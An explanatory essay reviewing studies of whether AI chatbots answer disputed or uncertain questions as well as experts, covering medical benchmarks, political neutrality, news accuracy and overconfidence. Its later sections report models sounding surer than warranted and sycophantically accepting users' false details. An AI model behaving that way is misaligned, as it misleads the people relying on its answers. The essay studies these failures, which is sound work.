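In December 2021, eleven months before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI published *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which describes training the language model GPT-3 to write paragraph-length answers to open-ended questions. The model searched the web, quoted passages and cited them in its answers. The questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and some have no definite correct answer. One question, which the team picked at random, asks why people decided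 that certain words were "bad". WebGPT answered that there is no single reason, because each word has its own history.

The model first learned from about 6,000 examples of people researching and answering questions in the same browser. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the team used most of these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model rated highest.

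Judges preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The 56% result is more meaningful because the demonstrators used the same tools as the model, and both sets of answers came with references that the judges could check. For the Reddit comparison, the team removed WebGPT's references and hired new judges, but the two sets of answers still differed in style. Many of the Reddit questions had also attracted only a few low-effort answers.

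So in 2021 OpenAI had a system whose answers people liked at least as much as answers written by a person using a search engine. On the lenient reading of "good", the milestone was probably feasible before ChatGPT and before the 2022 survey in which researchers typically expected it in 2032.

WebGPT did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was below human performance. WebGPT was probably more reliable on ordinary questions, because these are deliberately tricky and the team cut the answers to 50 tokens (about 40 words). Even so, it's hard to argue that WebGPT met the middle reading, which requires answers to be true.

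### Do chatbots answer medical questions as well as doctors?

The best-known early comparison is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions Posted to a Public Social Media Forum* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), which gave ChatGPT 195 questions that doctors had answered on Reddit. Health professionals, who didn't know which answer was which, preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of evaluations. They rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the doctors'.

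The doctors were a weak comparison, though, because they were volunteers whose replies averaged 52 words, while ChatGPT's averaged 211. The questions were also mostly about one person's symptoms, so answering them required judgement under uncertainty but not a fair account of a scientific dispute.

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* tested newer models on similar Reddit questions. Assessors rated the answers in ten areas, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got more than 90% approval in nine of them. GPT-5 did so in seven, but not in recognising uncertainty. Replies from Reddit users tagged as physicians did far worse, with at least 45% disapproval in nine areas.

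OpenAI has built harder medical tests that compare chatbots' answers with those of stronger opponents. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors to develop HealthBench, a 2025 test with 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 scoring criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. One of its seven themes is responding under uncertainty, so it comes closer to measuring the milestone than most medical tests. The AI model GPT-4.1 marks the answers.

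Its successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that its scoring adjusts for length, which removes some of the advantage of a long answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
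| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

If anything, the choice of cases made the test harder for the models. About a third came from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI deliberately included a large share of the hardest conversations.

But it's odd that doctors with unlimited time earned less than half the points. Perhaps their answers left out a lot that other doctors consider important, or perhaps the rubrics require more than a good answer needs. The scores show that some models meet these rubrics at least as well as doctors do, but not necessarily that their answers are as good.

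OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a more direct comparison. Physicians again wrote answers with unlimited time and web access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians judged these alongside answers from several models. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, available to ChatGPT's free users, above the physicians on qualities including accuracy, completeness and communication. The panel also found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for necessary context.

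This is the best evidence that a chatbot can answer as well as an expert, and its field includes one of the survey's three examples, the safety of chiropractors. The main reservation is that OpenAI was testing its own product. It's also unclear how well the result applies to questions on which experts disagree.

### Describing a dispute fairly

An answer about a dispute should include the serious positions and leave out spurious ones. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) turns these two requirements into fractions. If H is the set of views that people hold or regard as defensible, and M is the set of views in the model's answer, then

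coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H| and validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|,

where |M ∩ H| is the number of views that appear in both sets. Suppose demographers recognise three main explanations for falling birth rates. A model that gives two of them and adds two that no demographer would defend has a coverage of 2/3 and a validity of 2/4.

Neither fraction reflects how well supported each view is. If H included the view that thylacines survive, a misleading answer that gave survival and extinction equal space would score 100% on both.

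In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked people on opposite sides of a dispute to judge the answers. They recruited 7,434 Americans and covered 20 issues, including abortion and gun control. They call an answer neutral if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, and if the two sides' approval is as close to equal as possible. So an answer with approval scores of 0.70 and 0.68 is more neutral than one with 0.85 and 0.50.

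Every issue had at least one answer that got high approval from both sides. The most successful answers, which GPT-5.4 wrote on request, gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5%, and was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that simply took their own side.

The models can describe a dispute in a way that both sides accept, but they don't reliably do so without special instructions. By default, answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick got more approval from liberals than from conservatives on average, while Grok 4.1's didn't.

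These disputes are about values, however, and Stray and colleagues deliberately left out factual ones, such as whether climate change is happening. Giving each side a paragraph suits a dispute over values, such as abortion, better than a factual question, such as the one about the thylacine.

*Polistemics* (2026) comes closer to testing factual uncertainty. It examined how GPT, Claude and Qwen models handle information about German and Dutch political parties, including when that information is missing, vague or contradictory. With good information, the models treated parties about equally, and scores for German parties ranged from 94% to 99%. The gaps grew when the information was poor. In the worst case, with information missing, Qwen scored 28 percentage points lower for the left-wing party Die Linke than for the other parties. The gaps came mostly from how faithfully the models followed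 the sources and how they handled uncertainty, and had little to do with open partiality.

Newer models aren't consistently more even-handed. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores models on whether their tone and helpfulness stay the same across pairs of politically opposed prompts. GPT-4 averaged 40.8%, GPT-5 64.7% and the later GPT-5.5 57.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 got 51.8%, and Grok 4.3 got 48.4%, below Grok 4.1 Fast's 67.5%.

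### Do chatbots sound surer than they should?

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can check a model's confidence by seeing whether the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true about 80% of the time. They can't do that for undecided questions, so they have to ask whether a knowledgeable reader would find the answer overconfident.

The largest study of this kind is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists judged 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion.

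They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%.

Several of the questions have no definite answer. The results for individual questions exclude sourcing problems. Answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which depends on an undefined standard much as the chiropractor question does, had significant problems 40% of the time. The figure was 47% for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 46% for why the US bombed Yemen, but only 9% for how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. It was also low, at 16%, for why Donald Trump wants to buy Greenland, even though that question has no settled answer. So the lack of a definite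 answer doesn't fully explain where the assistants did badly, and the EBU and BBC also blame fast-moving stories and complicated timelines.

The journalists often complained about overconfidence. One BBC evaluator wrote that Gemini "fails to answer the question with a simple and accurate 'we don't know'". The assistants refused only 0.5% of questions, but a low refusal rate isn't bad in itself, since assistants should respond even to questions with no settled answer.

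The study tested ChatGPT running GPT-4o and Gemini running 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models. The assistants were already improving at the time. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months, and problems in separating fact from opinion had fallen from 12% to 3%. The broadcasters don't seem to have repeated the study, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure in July 2026.

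The nearest thing to an update is from February 2026. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC stories, typically less than a day old. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. Without web search, accuracy fell to between 51% and 61%. The best systems also lost 11–13% when they had to write their own answers. Chatbots have therefore become much better at finding recent facts, but all these questions had a definite answer, so the test doesn't show whether they have become less overconfident.

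For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the most sensitive questions. But several models left out necessary caveats, for instance by describing rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied throughout the UK.

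*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did badly at recognising questions they couldn't properly answer. Its marking scheme would suit the chiropractor question well. When a question is too vague, a model passes if it asks what the user means or sets out several perspectives, and fails if it gives a single answer without caveats. It tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, so its results are only weak evidence about current ones.

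### Do they change the answer to suit the user?

A model that tells users what they want to hear is called sycophantic. This behavior is a particular risk on undecided questions because there's no accepted answer for the model to stick to. Someone who is sure they saw a thylacine last week should get the same assessment of the evidence as anyone else.

The most worrying recent result is that chatbots are much less accurate when a question contains a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues subtly altered the facts in some of their news questions, as a user who misremembered a story might. Models that scored 88–96% on the normal questions scored only 19–70% on the altered ones. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

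Chatbots did much better with well-known falsehoods. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, gave six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot caught the falsehood, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

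The difference may be that a propaganda claim has usually attracted fact-checks that a chatbot can find, while nobody has written a rebuttal of one user's faulty memory. Undecided questions could resemble either case. For example, many articles assess thylacine sightings in general, but none will cover the sighting a user claims to have had last week.

AI companies measure sycophancy themselves. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 in Anthropic's automated audit, against 1.77 for Opus 5, on a scale from 1 (least sycophantic) to 10 (most). The lower score is encouraging, but Anthropic defines sycophancy for this audit as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. A model could avoid all three and still drop a caveat after a user objected to it twice.

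### Which reading of "good" do the results support?

The lenient reading is the easiest to settle, because it depends on whether ordinary readers find the answers useful. WebGPT probably met it in 2021, and ChatGPT's results against the Reddit doctors also suggest that it has been met. Those doctors were weak competition, but the lenient reading doesn't require an AI to outperform anyone.

Whether chatbots meet the middle reading depends on the subject and on how the user asks. The physicians' ratings of GPT-5.5 Instant are good evidence that they do in health, since the panel judged accuracy and OpenAI's examples of failures included missing context. The missing caveats that Full Fact found are evidence against them in other subjects, as are the answers that Suzgun and colleagues got when their questions contained a mistake. A judge who wants answers that are usually true and suitably cautious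 could reasonably pass the 2026 models, unless the judge also requires this when the user is confused.

OpenAI's comparisons with physicians are the only strong evidence that the milestone has been met on the strict reading, and they cover only medicine. For a disputed question, the strict reading also requires specialists on each side to accept the answer as fair. Stray and colleagues came closest to testing this, but they used members of the public as judges and asked about political issues. There is no comparable test in which demographers who disagree about why birth rates fell judge a chatbot's account of their dispute.
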